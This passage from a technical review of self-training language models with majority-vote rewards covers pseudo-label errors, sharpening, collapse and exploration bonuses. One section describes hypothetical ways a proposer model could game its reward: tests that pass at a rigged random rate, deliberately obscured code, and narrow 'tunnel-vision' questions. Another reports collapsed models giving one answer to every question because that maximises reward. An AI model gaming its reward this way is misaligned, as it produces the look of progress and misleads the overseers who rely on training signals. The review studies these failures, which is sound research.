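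If a question has no single right answer, no pseudo-label for it can be correct. If only 27.64% of the kept questions were valid, as in the fifth round of the R-Zero run described earlier, label accuracy could be at most 27.64% under a fair answer key. All the accuracy figures in the table are higher. Either those runs produced many more valid questions, or the answer key gave single answers to flawed questions and the solver's default answers often matched them. Both are possible, because the runs used different models and training settings.

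*Questioning the Questions* separates the causes more directly because it also reports label accuracy on valid questions only. After ten rounds of R-Zero, 49% of the generated questions were valid, somewhat more than in the fifth round, but the majority answer was correct on only 2.06% of the valid ones. About 51% of all majority answers were therefore wrong because the question was flawed, 48% were wrong on valid questions, and 1% were right. With R-Quest, the paper's proposed remedy, accuracy on valid questions was still 54.69% after ten rounds.

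So flawed questions can't directly account for all of the wrong labels. They may contribute indirectly, because the solver had spent nine rounds training partly on such questions. The 2.06% is also a strict figure, because missing answers and cases the judge couldn't resolve count as wrong. The solver's average on outside mathematics benchmarks had fallen from a peak of 49.10 in the third round to 34.60 by the tenth, still far above 2%. The valid questions R-Zero generated must therefore have been unusually difficult for this solver, or the solver must have become much worse at that kind of question.

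Majorities can also be wrong when every question is sound. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models on questions about videos whose correct answers come from running a program. The majority answer was wrong in 56.8% of its eight-sample groups with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48.2% with an 8-billion-parameter model. With the smaller model, filtering for agreement would have kept a wrong label for 21.3% of all groups. The error rate stayed between 50.8% and 53.5% at every difficulty level, so difficulty doesn't explain the errors well either.

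Label accuracy also doesn't predict when a solver will start to get worse. Huang and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels matched Gemini's answers. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the third round, when only 48.8% of its labels matched. They conclude that wrong labels aren't the only cause of the decline and suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce the variety of a model's outputs or amplify its biases.

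### How a proposer can hold the solve rate steady and teach nothing

Even valid questions with correct answers wouldn't guarantee that the solver learns anything useful. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain why by analysing their own system, in which one model plants bugs in software and then tries to repair them. The system uses tests instead of votes to decide whether a repair works.

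For a bug that the solver repairs in a fraction s of its eight attempts, the proposer earns 1 − 1.8s. If the solver succeeds every time or never, the proposer gets −0.8. This rewards rare successes, but a bug that is too hard risks eight failures. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward for a valid bug is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸,

which is highest at p ≈ 0.26. (The researchers give "around 0.2".) The solver does best by repairing everything, while the proposer does best by keeping the success rate near this target.

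A sufficiently capable proposer can keep the solver's pass rate at the target regardless of the solver's skill. If the proposer controls the tests, it can write a test that passes at random with the target probability. A rule against randomness wouldn't prevent this, because the test could compute a pass or fail from the exact text of the submitted code, and the result would look random to the solver. If the proposer can't change the tests, it can add a random failure to the program and make the code too obscure for the solver to find it. The solver then has nothing to learn that would improve its chances.

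A proposer with less freedom can rely on a single way of adjusting difficulty. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the proposer can keep adding digits as the solver improves. The success rate stays near the target, but the solver practises only multiplication. The researchers call this a "tunnel-vision" strategy.

A question with two evenly split readings resembles the random test because the solver in effect picks a reading at random, and being better at mathematics doesn't change the odds. But when votes determine the reward, the solver can earn more on an ambiguous question by always choosing the same reading, whereas it can't beat a truly random test. The proposer would then get less reward for that kind of question and would have to find another phrase that divides the samples.

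These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report finding them in their own system. They add that even a very capable proposer might not devise them if it didn't know how its training worked. But simpler versions can arise without planning, because GRPO makes the proposer more likely to repeat any kind of question that has earned a high reward.

R-Zero's output shows this kind of narrowing. *Questioning the Questions* reports that by the fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample of 200 from the solver's training data. The share of the five most common types rose from 17% in the first round to 69% in the fifth. R-Zero's repetition penalty did little to stop this because it compares wording. It split the most common type into 22 groups, and since the penalty grows with group size, each question lost only a small part of its reward. The narrowing fits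 the tunnel-vision account, but it doesn't show that the proposer was adjusting the difficulty of these types to keep the vote split.

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises a related objection about models that learn to use image-processing tools. R-Zero's reward measures how uncertain the solver is about a problem, but not whether solving it would make the solver better at using tools.

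Wei and colleagues recommend basing questions on large collections of real material, such as existing software or documents, and stopping before the proposer drifts far from its original instructions. Both measures limit the search for questions that meet the target without helping the model learn. Using real material may also lead to fewer contradictory questions, although they don't test this in their analysis.

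### Rewarding disagreement between different solvers

R-Zero's proposer gets no reward for a question on which the solver always gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Selvendran and Zhang (2026) tried to address this by adding a reward for disagreement among three solvers. These were a Qwen3-4B solver trained with R-Zero, the same solver sampled with more randomness, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

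Each solver answers a question ten times, and a program takes each solver's most common answer. The disagreement reward is the entropy of these three answers divided by log 3. It is 0 if all three match, about 0.58 if two match, and 1 if all three differ. The proposer's full reward is

min(s, 1 − s) + 0.5 × disagreement − repetition penalty,

where s is now the majority share among all 30 answers. The first term is half of R-Zero's original reward.

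Suppose both Qwen solvers always read a question one way and Llama always reads it the other way. A reward based on the Qwen solver alone would be 0. With the new formula, s is 0.67 and the proposer receives 0.33 + 0.29 = 0.62, before any repetition penalty. If each solver gave its own default answer to an ill-posed question, the proposer would receive 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83. The new formula can therefore expose a mistake that one model makes consistently, as Selvendran and Zhang intended, but it also rewards ambiguous and ill-posed questions to which a single solver no longer gives varying answers.

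Two of the three solvers share weights, so much of the disagreement probably depends on whether Llama's answer differs from Qwen's. When only Llama's answer differs, the question might have two readings, or Llama might have made a mistake. The proposer gets the same reward in either case.

The average score on three sets of competition mathematics problems rose from 44.35% with R-Zero to 45.69% with the new reward. On the easier problems of GSM8K, accuracy fell by 0.60 percentage points. The R-Zero solver came from the first round, while the new solver came after a further round of proposer training, so some of the gain could come from the extra training instead of the new reward.

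Over eight batches of proposer training, the average disagreement reward rose from 0.609 to 0.718, so the proposer learned to write questions that divided the solvers. Selvendran and Zhang interpret this disagreement as a sign of difficulty, but they didn't report how many of the questions were well-posed or how many pseudo-labels were correct. They call a question "valid" if a program could extract it from the proposer's output. The rise could therefore come from harder questions, more ambiguous ones or both. With only one round of training, the experiment also can't show whether the new reward avoids R-Zero's later decline.

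## How does a weak majority turn into a confident false consensus?

During training, the model answers the same questions repeatedly, and each update changes which answers it is likely to give in the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that starts when the most common answer is wrong. The update makes that answer more likely, so it takes a larger share of the next vote.

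The average reward on an ambiguous question starts lower than on a clear one, but rises during training until the two are equal. This increase looks like progress whether or not the answer the model settles on is right.

### A lead of five points

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C to a question with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Under a graded agreement reward, each sample's reward is the probability that another sample gives the same answer, so the reward is 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C. The average reward is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345.

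Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse this process for a model with one adjustable score per answer. In one of their two versions, each update changes an answer's score by the step size η times the difference between its reward and the average reward. This is the same as multiplying each answer's probability by e^(η × reward) and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. With η = 2, the example develops as follows.

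| Update | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.345 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.351 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 0.338 | 0.148 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.289 | 0.086 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 0.779 | 0.185 | 0.037 | 0.642 |
| 5 | 0.923 | 0.067 | 0.010 | 0.857 |
| 6 | 0.985 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.971 |

B gains slightly at first because its reward of 0.35 is just above the average of 0.345. The first update raises the average to 0.362, and B declines from then on. The average reward nearly triples over the six updates, although the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If B had started at 0.40 and A at 0.35, B would have won by the same steps.

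A smaller lead only delays the result. From 0.376, 0.374 and 0.25, A passes 98% at the eleventh update instead of the sixth.

The table uses expected rewards, but the results of real votes vary by chance. With 64 samples drawn at the starting probabilities, B or C would win the vote about a third of the time. Such wins can move B or C into the lead, most easily in the first few updates, while the gap is small.

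### Sharpening

He et al. prove a similar result for the majority-vote reward. They call the effect sharpening, because training amplifies a preference the model already had. Their training objective is the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current model. Fully maximising this objective for one vote multiplies the winning answer's odds by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a winning answer with a probability of 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three such updates. One gradient step makes only part of that change, so real training is slower.

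By the theorem, the winning answer's probability approaches 1 if the same answer wins every vote and keeps gaining. Responses that reach this answer keep their original proportions relative to each other, and all other responses disappear. On the question about the train with no stated speed, the model would keep the various responses that assume 60 km/h and lose the one that points out the missing speed. The same answer is least likely to win every vote on closely split questions, where small groups often have different winners.

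He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, to see how often training changes the model's preferred answer. They rewarded low entropy instead of using a vote. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether right or wrong. Two of the other three went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even while the model's most likely response was wrong.

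### How often is the leading answer wrong?

Whether sharpening helps therefore depends on how often the model's leading answer is right. A model's accuracy after TTRL gives some indication of this. Liao and colleagues report it for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, which sorts problems into five levels of difficulty.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 22.3% |
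| After TTRL | 95.0% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 69.7% | 47.0% |

If training had made all the samples agree on every question, these accuracies would equal the share of questions with a correct majority. The majority answer would then be wrong on 5% of level 1 questions and 53% of level 5 questions. This is a rough estimate, since the samples may still disagree on some questions. The untrained model does about as badly on the easiest problems as on the hardest, which suggests that part of the gain comes from learning the required answer format.

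In the *Tempo-Zero* experiments on video questions, the share of wrong majorities was nearly the same at every difficulty level, so difficulty doesn't always predict false majorities.

Agreement training can also lower accuracy. Liao and colleagues applied TTRL to logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. Accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6%. This may be partly because each puzzle has only four possible answers, so mistakes coincide more easily than in competition mathematics.

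### Rise and fall

Sharpening alone would make accuracy rise, then level off once the model consistently gave its initially most common answer to each question. In long runs on large training sets, accuracy instead rises and then falls.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems taken mainly from a competition-training website. At first, accuracy on three other competition sets rose about as fast as it did in training with reference answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with reference answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. When accuracy collapsed, the model's reward for agreeing with itself and its distance from the starting model both jumped. On the MATH training set, a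 similar collapse came after more than two passes through the problems.

He et al. found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They tested majority voting and four confidence rewards, and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the drift penalty and the number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable choices, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

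The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because every extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

#### What determines when collapse comes?

He et al. define the collapse step as the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those an answer key would give. Seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed between steps 14 and 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with reference answers. They conclude that the model's prior, meaning how well its initial confidence tracks correctness, determines when it collapses.

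The evidence supports this as an explanation for differences between models, but other factors matter too. The seven figures come from deliberately aggressive settings that speed up collapse. Other batch sizes and numbers of samples changed the steps at which the models collapsed, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable.

The number of training problems also had a large effect. In 600-step runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model never collapsed when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but always did when trained on 512 or more. Training on the smaller sets also moved the model less from its starting point.

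However, a small training set doesn't prevent false consensus on its own questions. In one run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which nearly all the starting majorities were wrong. After 100 steps, every pseudo-label was wrong and agreement was still growing, although accuracy on other tests had improved.

### One answer for every question

Shafayat and colleagues found that their collapsed model produced almost random tokens followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. They explain that giving the same response to every input earns the highest possible reward.

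This explains why the reward permits the collapse, but the reward would be just as high for a model that answered every question correctly, or for one that converged on its initially most likely answer to each question, as the sharpening theorem predicts. The single template answer must have been easier for training to reach, and analysing questions one at a time can't explain why.

A weak majority probably turns into a confident false consensus because the model uses the same weights for every question. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each and single-letter answers. The model's answers to most of the questions settled on the same letter, and some that had already collapsed to one letter switched to a different one. If the questions had been independent, each would have kept its own leading letter. This fits the earlier finding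 by Wilson and colleagues that the model's output on a question changes mostly because of the other questions in the batch.

Ambiguous and ill-posed questions may contribute to this collapse. A model relies more on habit to answer them, so the same default answer may have a slight lead on many of them. Each vote for the default then pushes the shared weights in the same direction, until the default starts winning even on questions that used to be clear. None of these experiments traced a collapse to particular questions, so this remains a hypothesis.

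Some tasks have a default answer that a model can give for any input. In *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave a video-generating model a photograph and a phrase such as "luggage in front of person in brown sweater". The prompt told the model to paint the described object red, creating a mask, or to leave the photograph unchanged if nothing matched. An unchanged photograph has an empty mask, and any two empty masks agree exactly, which almost never happens when the model traces an object twice.

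Ni and colleagues warn that rewarding a model's current samples for agreeing with each other can lead to empty masks. They didn't test this. They calculated a consensus mask for each photograph before reinforcement learning and kept it fixed, so the model couldn't increase its reward by changing what its samples agreed on.

A fixed target interrupts the feedback loop but keeps any mistakes it already contains. When all ten samples from the untrained model painted the same pixel, that pixel belonged to the described object only 64.6% of the time. In a maze task, training on fixed targets raised the share of valid routes from 66.1% to 95.6%. In most of the remaining failures, all four test samples shared the same route into a hole.

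### How much exploration prevents collapse?

A common remedy is exploration, which here means any term in the reward or training objective that keeps the model's probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang calculated how strong this term must be. In their simplest case, the model receives the graded agreement reward, and an exploration term of strength c pulls the probabilities of n possible answers towards equality. Two thresholds separate three outcomes.

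| Strength of exploration | With three answers | With ten answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/n | Below 0.333 | Below 0.100 | The initial favourite wins |
| Between the thresholds | 0.333 to 0.375 | 0.100 to 0.278 | Depends on the starting probabilities |
| Above n/(4(n − 1)) | Above 0.375 | Above 0.278 | All answers become equally likely |

Even weak exploration limits how dominant the leading answer becomes. In the earlier example, A would end at about 93% with c = 0.1. With c = 0.3, it would end at about 72%, with B and C at 14% each.

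Between the thresholds, preventing collapse is easiest early on. If the leading answer has probability M and the others are equally likely, preventing collapse requires c to exceed

n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M).

For three answers with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, this is 0.36. The required strength rises until the leading answer's probability reaches one half, and from then on only the upper threshold is enough.

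Majority-vote rewards need much stronger exploration than the graded reward. With ten answers and groups of 16, the thresholds are 0.363 and 0.766 for majority vote, and 0.088 and 0.243 for the graded reward. The drift penalty in TTRL has a strength of 0.001, far below all of these. The comparison with TTRL is rough because its penalty acts on individual tokens and pulls the model towards an earlier version of itself instead of towards equal probabilities.

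#### Why exploration can't correct a wrong majority

Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike can't change their order. Suppose B starts out less probable than A. To overtake A, B would first have to become equally probable. But equally probable answers receive equal updates, so they stay equal, and the same argument run backwards in time shows that they must have been equal from the start. Since B started out less probable, it can never catch up with A.

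If B is the correct answer in the example, exploration with c = 0.3 keeps its probability at 14%, so an outside check could still find it, but A remains the most common answer. Likewise, exploration could preserve the reply that the train's arrival time can't be determined, but couldn't make it more likely than 11:00. Stronger exploration would make that reply exactly as likely as 10:12, a time based on an invented speed.

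The proof covers the expected updates for a single question with its own scores. Sampling noise and shared weights can reorder the answers, as happened in the test with letters, but neither systematically favours the correct one.

### What a bonus for rare answers costs

A more practical form of exploration gives rare answers a bonus. Each sample's bonus is a weight times −log of the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. Suppose a group of eight is close to collapse, with seven samples giving the leading answer and one giving another.

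- The vote pays each of the seven samples 1 and the other sample 0.
- Before weighting, the bonus is log(8/7) ≈ 0.13 for each of the seven and log 8 ≈ 2.08 for the other.

The rare answer comes out ahead if the weight is above 1/log(G − 1), where G is the number of samples in the group. This threshold is about 0.514 for a group of 8 and 0.241 for a group of 64.

This assumes that the bonus enters the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the group of eight, the division roughly triples the gap that the vote creates between winning and losing answers. A bonus added after the division must therefore be about three times as large to undo a collapse, which means a weight of 1.55. A weight of about 1.38 is enough to protect a model that still gives many different answers.

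Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems for 200 steps, with eight samples per group. They chose the problems so that the model's most common initial answer was wrong for half of them. Among problems that were not nearly unanimous at the start, 66% to 79% collapsed without a bonus, meaning that one answer made up at least 95% of the samples. When the bonus was applied with a weight of 0.6 before the division, at most 1.9% collapsed. When it was applied with the same weight after the division, 62% to 77% collapsed.

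The next table shows the effect on accuracy. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is correct, and pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 is. The last column gives the accuracy when a separate model, trained to judge reasoning steps, chose one of 32 samples.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Chosen from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.354 | – | 0.603 |
| Trained without the bonus | 0.481 | 0.561 | 0.526 |
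| Trained with the bonus | 0.365 | 0.710 | 0.569 |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but lost nearly all of the gain in pass@1. It helps only if something else can pick out the correct answers, and even then the untrained model did better than either trained one. The most common answer was wrong on half of the problems, so sharpening could help less than on an ordinary benchmark. The results also come from a single model family.

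### What does collapse mean when several answers are legitimate?

Collapse is harmful when the winning answer is wrong. On a question with several acceptable answers, it can also be harmful when the winner is acceptable, because the model can lose the others.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, measured this loss on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in different countries. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. Ideally, its samples would match the distribution of that country's answers.

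The reward was designed to produce this spread. Each sample's reward was twice the share of people who gave its answer, minus the fraction of the other samples in the group that matched it. Matching other samples therefore lowered the reward, the opposite of what happens with an agreement reward. With two samples per question, however, the penalty for matching is the same for both, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. If the two answers have shares t₁ and t₂ among people, the first sample's advantage is t₁ − t₂, so training favours the more popular answer.

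After 200 training steps, at least 90% of the samples agreed on 97% of the test questions. The squared error between the model's distribution and the human one rose from 0.197 to 0.491. A corrected method, which credits each sample with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to 0.081. Larger groups helped only partly, as GRPO's error with four or eight samples was about 0.18, barely lower than before training.

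A majority-vote reward leads to the same result by design. If people's readings of the question about 3 and 10 March give answers of 7 days (60%), 6 days (30%) and 8 days (10%), a model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26 relative to that distribution.

Gao and colleagues found a similar loss in open-ended writing, using a reward that combined quality and variety. With groups of two, GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers among ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65. When they asked the trained model for a random prime between 1 and 50, it gave 23 in seven of ten attempts. The quality score of a single response rose from 7.58 to 9.04, so individual samples improved while the set became less useful, as with pass@1 and pass@32.

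Accuracy can't detect this kind of collapse. On the March question, accuracy would stay the same if the answer key accepted all three readings, and would rise if the key listed only 7. Detecting the collapse requires measuring how the answers are spread.

Reproducing that spread isn't always the right goal either. The person asking about March wants one specific count, and a random draw from the three readings would often miss it. A reply that gives 7 and explains which days it includes would be more useful, but a vote on extracted final answers gives it the same reward as a 7 with no explanation.

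## Why does training on wrong majorities often still help?

Sharpening often does no damage even when most majorities are wrong. When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of its pseudo-labels were correct, but training roughly tripled its accuracy. This is partly because a wrong pseudo-label still produces many correct rewards. The larger reason seems to be that the model uses the same weights for every question, so mistakes on different questions can cancel.

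### Correct zeros from wrong labels

A wrong answer should receive a reward of 0, and under a wrong pseudo-label it still does unless it matches that label. Zuo and colleagues call this correct reward a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer to a question is 24, and ten samples give 20 twice, 24 once and seven other numbers once each.

| Samples | Reward by vote | Reward by answer key | Advantage by vote | Advantage by answer key |
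|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (two samples) | 1 | 0 | +2.00 | −0.33 |
| 24 (one sample) | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | +3.00 |
| Other wrong answers (seven samples) | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.33 |

The pseudo-label is wrong, but seven of the ten rewards are right. In the earlier 6–3–1 vote on the zeros question, only one of the ten samples, the one that answered 21, got the right reward. Wrong answers therefore often get the correct reward of zero when they differ from one another, but rarely when they coincide.

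On AIME 2024, the model's answers scattered widely, and 92% of the initial rewards were correct. If every reward was right on the 37% of questions with a correct pseudo-label, about 87% were right on the rest. Weaker models can get more accurate rewards than stronger ones because their mistakes vary more.

However, reward accuracy overstates how good the update is. The winning samples always account for half of a group's total absolute advantage, so when the pseudo-label is wrong, at least half of that total moves the model in the wrong direction. In the table, the two samples that answered 20 have a combined advantage of +4, while the seven wrong answers that correctly received zero reward have a combined advantage of −3.5. These correct zeros discourage many wrong answers, but they don't identify 24 as the right one.

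Correct zeros also help less on ambiguous or ill-posed questions. In the vote on the train question with no stated speed, three of the ten samples correctly received a zero. No sample did on the March question, because every losing answer was based on an acceptable reading.

### How much does a question affect its own answers?

Wilson and colleagues argue that training changes a model's output on a question more through the rest of the batch than through the question itself. In the Qwen3 models described earlier, the question itself accounted for less than 0.4% of that change. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 64 questions in a batch, it accounted for 0.83%.

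These percentages understate the contribution because the measure grows with the square of the update: a step ten times as large changed the output about a hundred times as much. Measured by the size of the update, 0.38% corresponds to about 6%. A question's own share also depends on batch size. With eight questions in a batch, it was 3% to 10% on the Qwen3 models and about 30% on the Llama model.

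In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a small step along the whole batch's majority-vote update would raise the expected reference-answer reward on 82% of them. The push towards the correct answer came almost entirely from the other questions in the batch, and it was about as strong as it would have been if every label had been correct.

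Training also helped on questions outside the training set. The untrained model had a wrong majority on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, 13 of these (20%) had a correct majority. Drawing fresh samples from the same model changed a wrong majority to a right one only about 7% of the time. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately couldn't produce this improvement.

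### Do votes and answer keys push the model the same way?

Wilson and colleagues scored the same samples by vote and by answer key, then calculated the training update from each set of scores. They measured how similar the two updates were by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the updates point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Even two updates based on correct answers differ if they come from different questions. When the researchers split the questions into halves, the reference-answer updates from the two halves had a cosine similarity between 0.37 and 0.84, depending on the model. A majority-vote update from one half was about as similar to the reference-answer update from the other half. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the two similarities were 0.600 and 0.606.

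They then estimated the cosine after correcting for the noise from using a limited number of questions. For five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, and every 95% confidence interval included 1. (A true cosine can't exceed 1, but an estimate can.) The intervals for the two Llama models extended down to 0.92 and 0.94, so a modest difference in direction remains possible for those models.

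### When do errors cancel?

The majority-vote update equals the reference-answer update plus an error from the questions with wrong pseudo-labels. If those errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of their number. The useful part of the update, which many questions share, grows in proportion to the number of questions, so it outweighs the errors in a large enough batch. If the errors share a direction, they grow just as fast as the useful part, and larger batches can't remove them.

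Wilson and colleagues express this as a formula for R, the size of the part of the error perpendicular to the reference-answer update, relative to that update. If errors are typically as large as individual questions' reference-answer updates, it simplifies to

R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the fraction with wrong pseudo-labels. ρ is the average alignment between the reference-answer updates for pairs of questions, and ρₑ is the same average for the errors. The next table gives R when 30% of pseudo-labels are wrong and ρ is 0.02, close to the value they measured on questions with a correct majority.

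| Questions in the batch | R if errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0) | R if errors are as aligned as the useful part (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

In the last column, R never falls below 0.30. This floor equals ε√(ρₑ/ρ), so the error rate still matters when errors are related. When they are unrelated, a large enough batch makes R as small as desired at any error rate.

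On Qwen3-4B-Base, the measured alignment between errors was 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards.

#### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

In a second test, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the researchers flipped some of the correct rewards, turning 1 into 0 or 0 into 1. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the rewards of the longest correct samples and the shortest incorrect ones, which favoured short responses on every question. The table shows the estimated cosine with the correct update.

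| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips shrink the expected update without changing its direction. At a 30% flip rate, the update keeps 40% of its size. When the length rule determines which 30% to flip, the update points slightly away from the correct one.

The votes gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these samples, and their estimated cosine was 0.997. Rewards that favoured one kind of response on every question did slightly worse. For example, using a randomly chosen sample's answer as the label gave 0.961, because this always favours frequent answers.

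### What if nearly every majority is wrong?

Cancellation is easiest to understand when a batch contains many correct pseudo-labels. He et al. tested a much harsher case in the 32-problem run mentioned earlier. They drew 64 samples for each candidate problem and kept the problems whose most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. At most two pseudo-labels were correct at any step, yet accuracy rose on two competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

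Each training batch held 32 problems, so it had almost no correctly labelled ones to offset the rest. Measurements by Wilson and colleagues suggest how such a batch could still help. On questions with wrong majorities, the majority-vote updates had an average alignment of 0.009, while the errors in those updates had almost none. Even the updates from wrongly labelled questions therefore shared a common direction, which was largely the one correct answers would have given.

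He et al. instead propose that a small training set changes the model only locally and leaves its general reasoning intact. This may explain why the model didn't collapse, but not why accuracy rose on other problems.

The researchers also trained on six problems individually, rewarding low entropy. For each one, the highest-reward sample was usually wrong, but the answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both were probably easy to correct. Their answers had already changed the same way when the researchers trained on those problems directly.

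#### How much of the gain is learning to present an answer?

Majority votes and answer keys may push the model in a common direction partly for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. At the first step of the Qwen3-4B-Base run, the program could extract an answer from only 67% of samples. Votes and answer keys both give the remaining samples a reward of 0, on every question, so training on either teaches the model to finish with an answer the program can extract.

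Earlier research had reported that training on entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy on MATH-500 by less than 5%. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked those labels, which were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked wrong, and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking program had missed answers written in a different form.

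When the same model was trained only on the 12,769 problems with wrong labels, its accuracy ended 8.5% to 10% below that of training on correct labels. This was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required box. The model trained on wrong labels did beat the untrained model when given one attempt at each problem, but was up to 6.1% worse when given several. So training on wrong answers can raise a benchmark score without teaching the model to solve more problems.

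Mixtures of right and wrong labels do less harm. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% made little difference in most settings. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the answers replaced, but Llama models on those subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did worse when 50% or more were replaced. Zhu and Kang found no safe level of wrong labels, and measured a loss of 1.5% when only 10% were wrong.

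Voting should be compared with training on wrong labels taken from the model itself. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes "active" wrong labels, which the model can produce, from "inactive" ones, which it can't. An inactive label matches no sample, so it produces no update. A wrong pseudo-label is always active, because at least one sample in the group gave it.

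### Similar updates can still lead to different models

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with majority votes and once with reference answers. After 20 steps, single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with reference answers. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples had risen by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with reference answers. Training on votes therefore achieved most of the improvement in individual answers but only about a quarter of the improvement in the model's most common answer.

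Larger batches may not close this gap. Doubling the batch to 512 questions had no clear effect at step 10, the only step tested. Errors can also build up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for reference-answer updates. The errors shared a direction only weakly, but they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

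These runs lasted 26 steps, while the late collapses described earlier often took hundreds. Over hundreds of steps, errors that start out unrelated can become related. A collapsing model can end up giving the same answer to whole batches of questions, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also observed in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. Nearly every wrong pseudo-label then pushes the model in the same direction, so the errors no longer cancel.

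Repeated training on a few questions is also risky. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2025 AIME, almost all of its pseudo-labels were wrong. Agreement rose towards 1 and accuracy fell to zero. This is consistent with the improvement He and colleagues found, because they tested their model on other problems. Test-time training is meant to improve answers to the training questions, and a wrong majority damages those answers most directly.

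### Would errors on ill-posed questions cancel?

None of these experiments measured how closely errors on ill-posed questions align, so any answer is an inference. The degree of alignment probably differs between the answers a model invents and its habit of inventing them.

The effects of rewarding specific wrong answers should mostly cancel out. Rewarding 11:00 for the train and 5 for the diagonal of an impossible rectangle reinforces two unrelated errors. The closest evidence comes from the 92 groups that Wilson and colleagues left out of their main comparison because an answer key would have produced no update. Adding these groups barely changed the estimated cosine (from 0.999 to 0.985), but R rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra votes therefore added a lot of noise to the batch but no detectable common direction. However, these were ordinary mathematics questions that the model had always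 got right or always got wrong.

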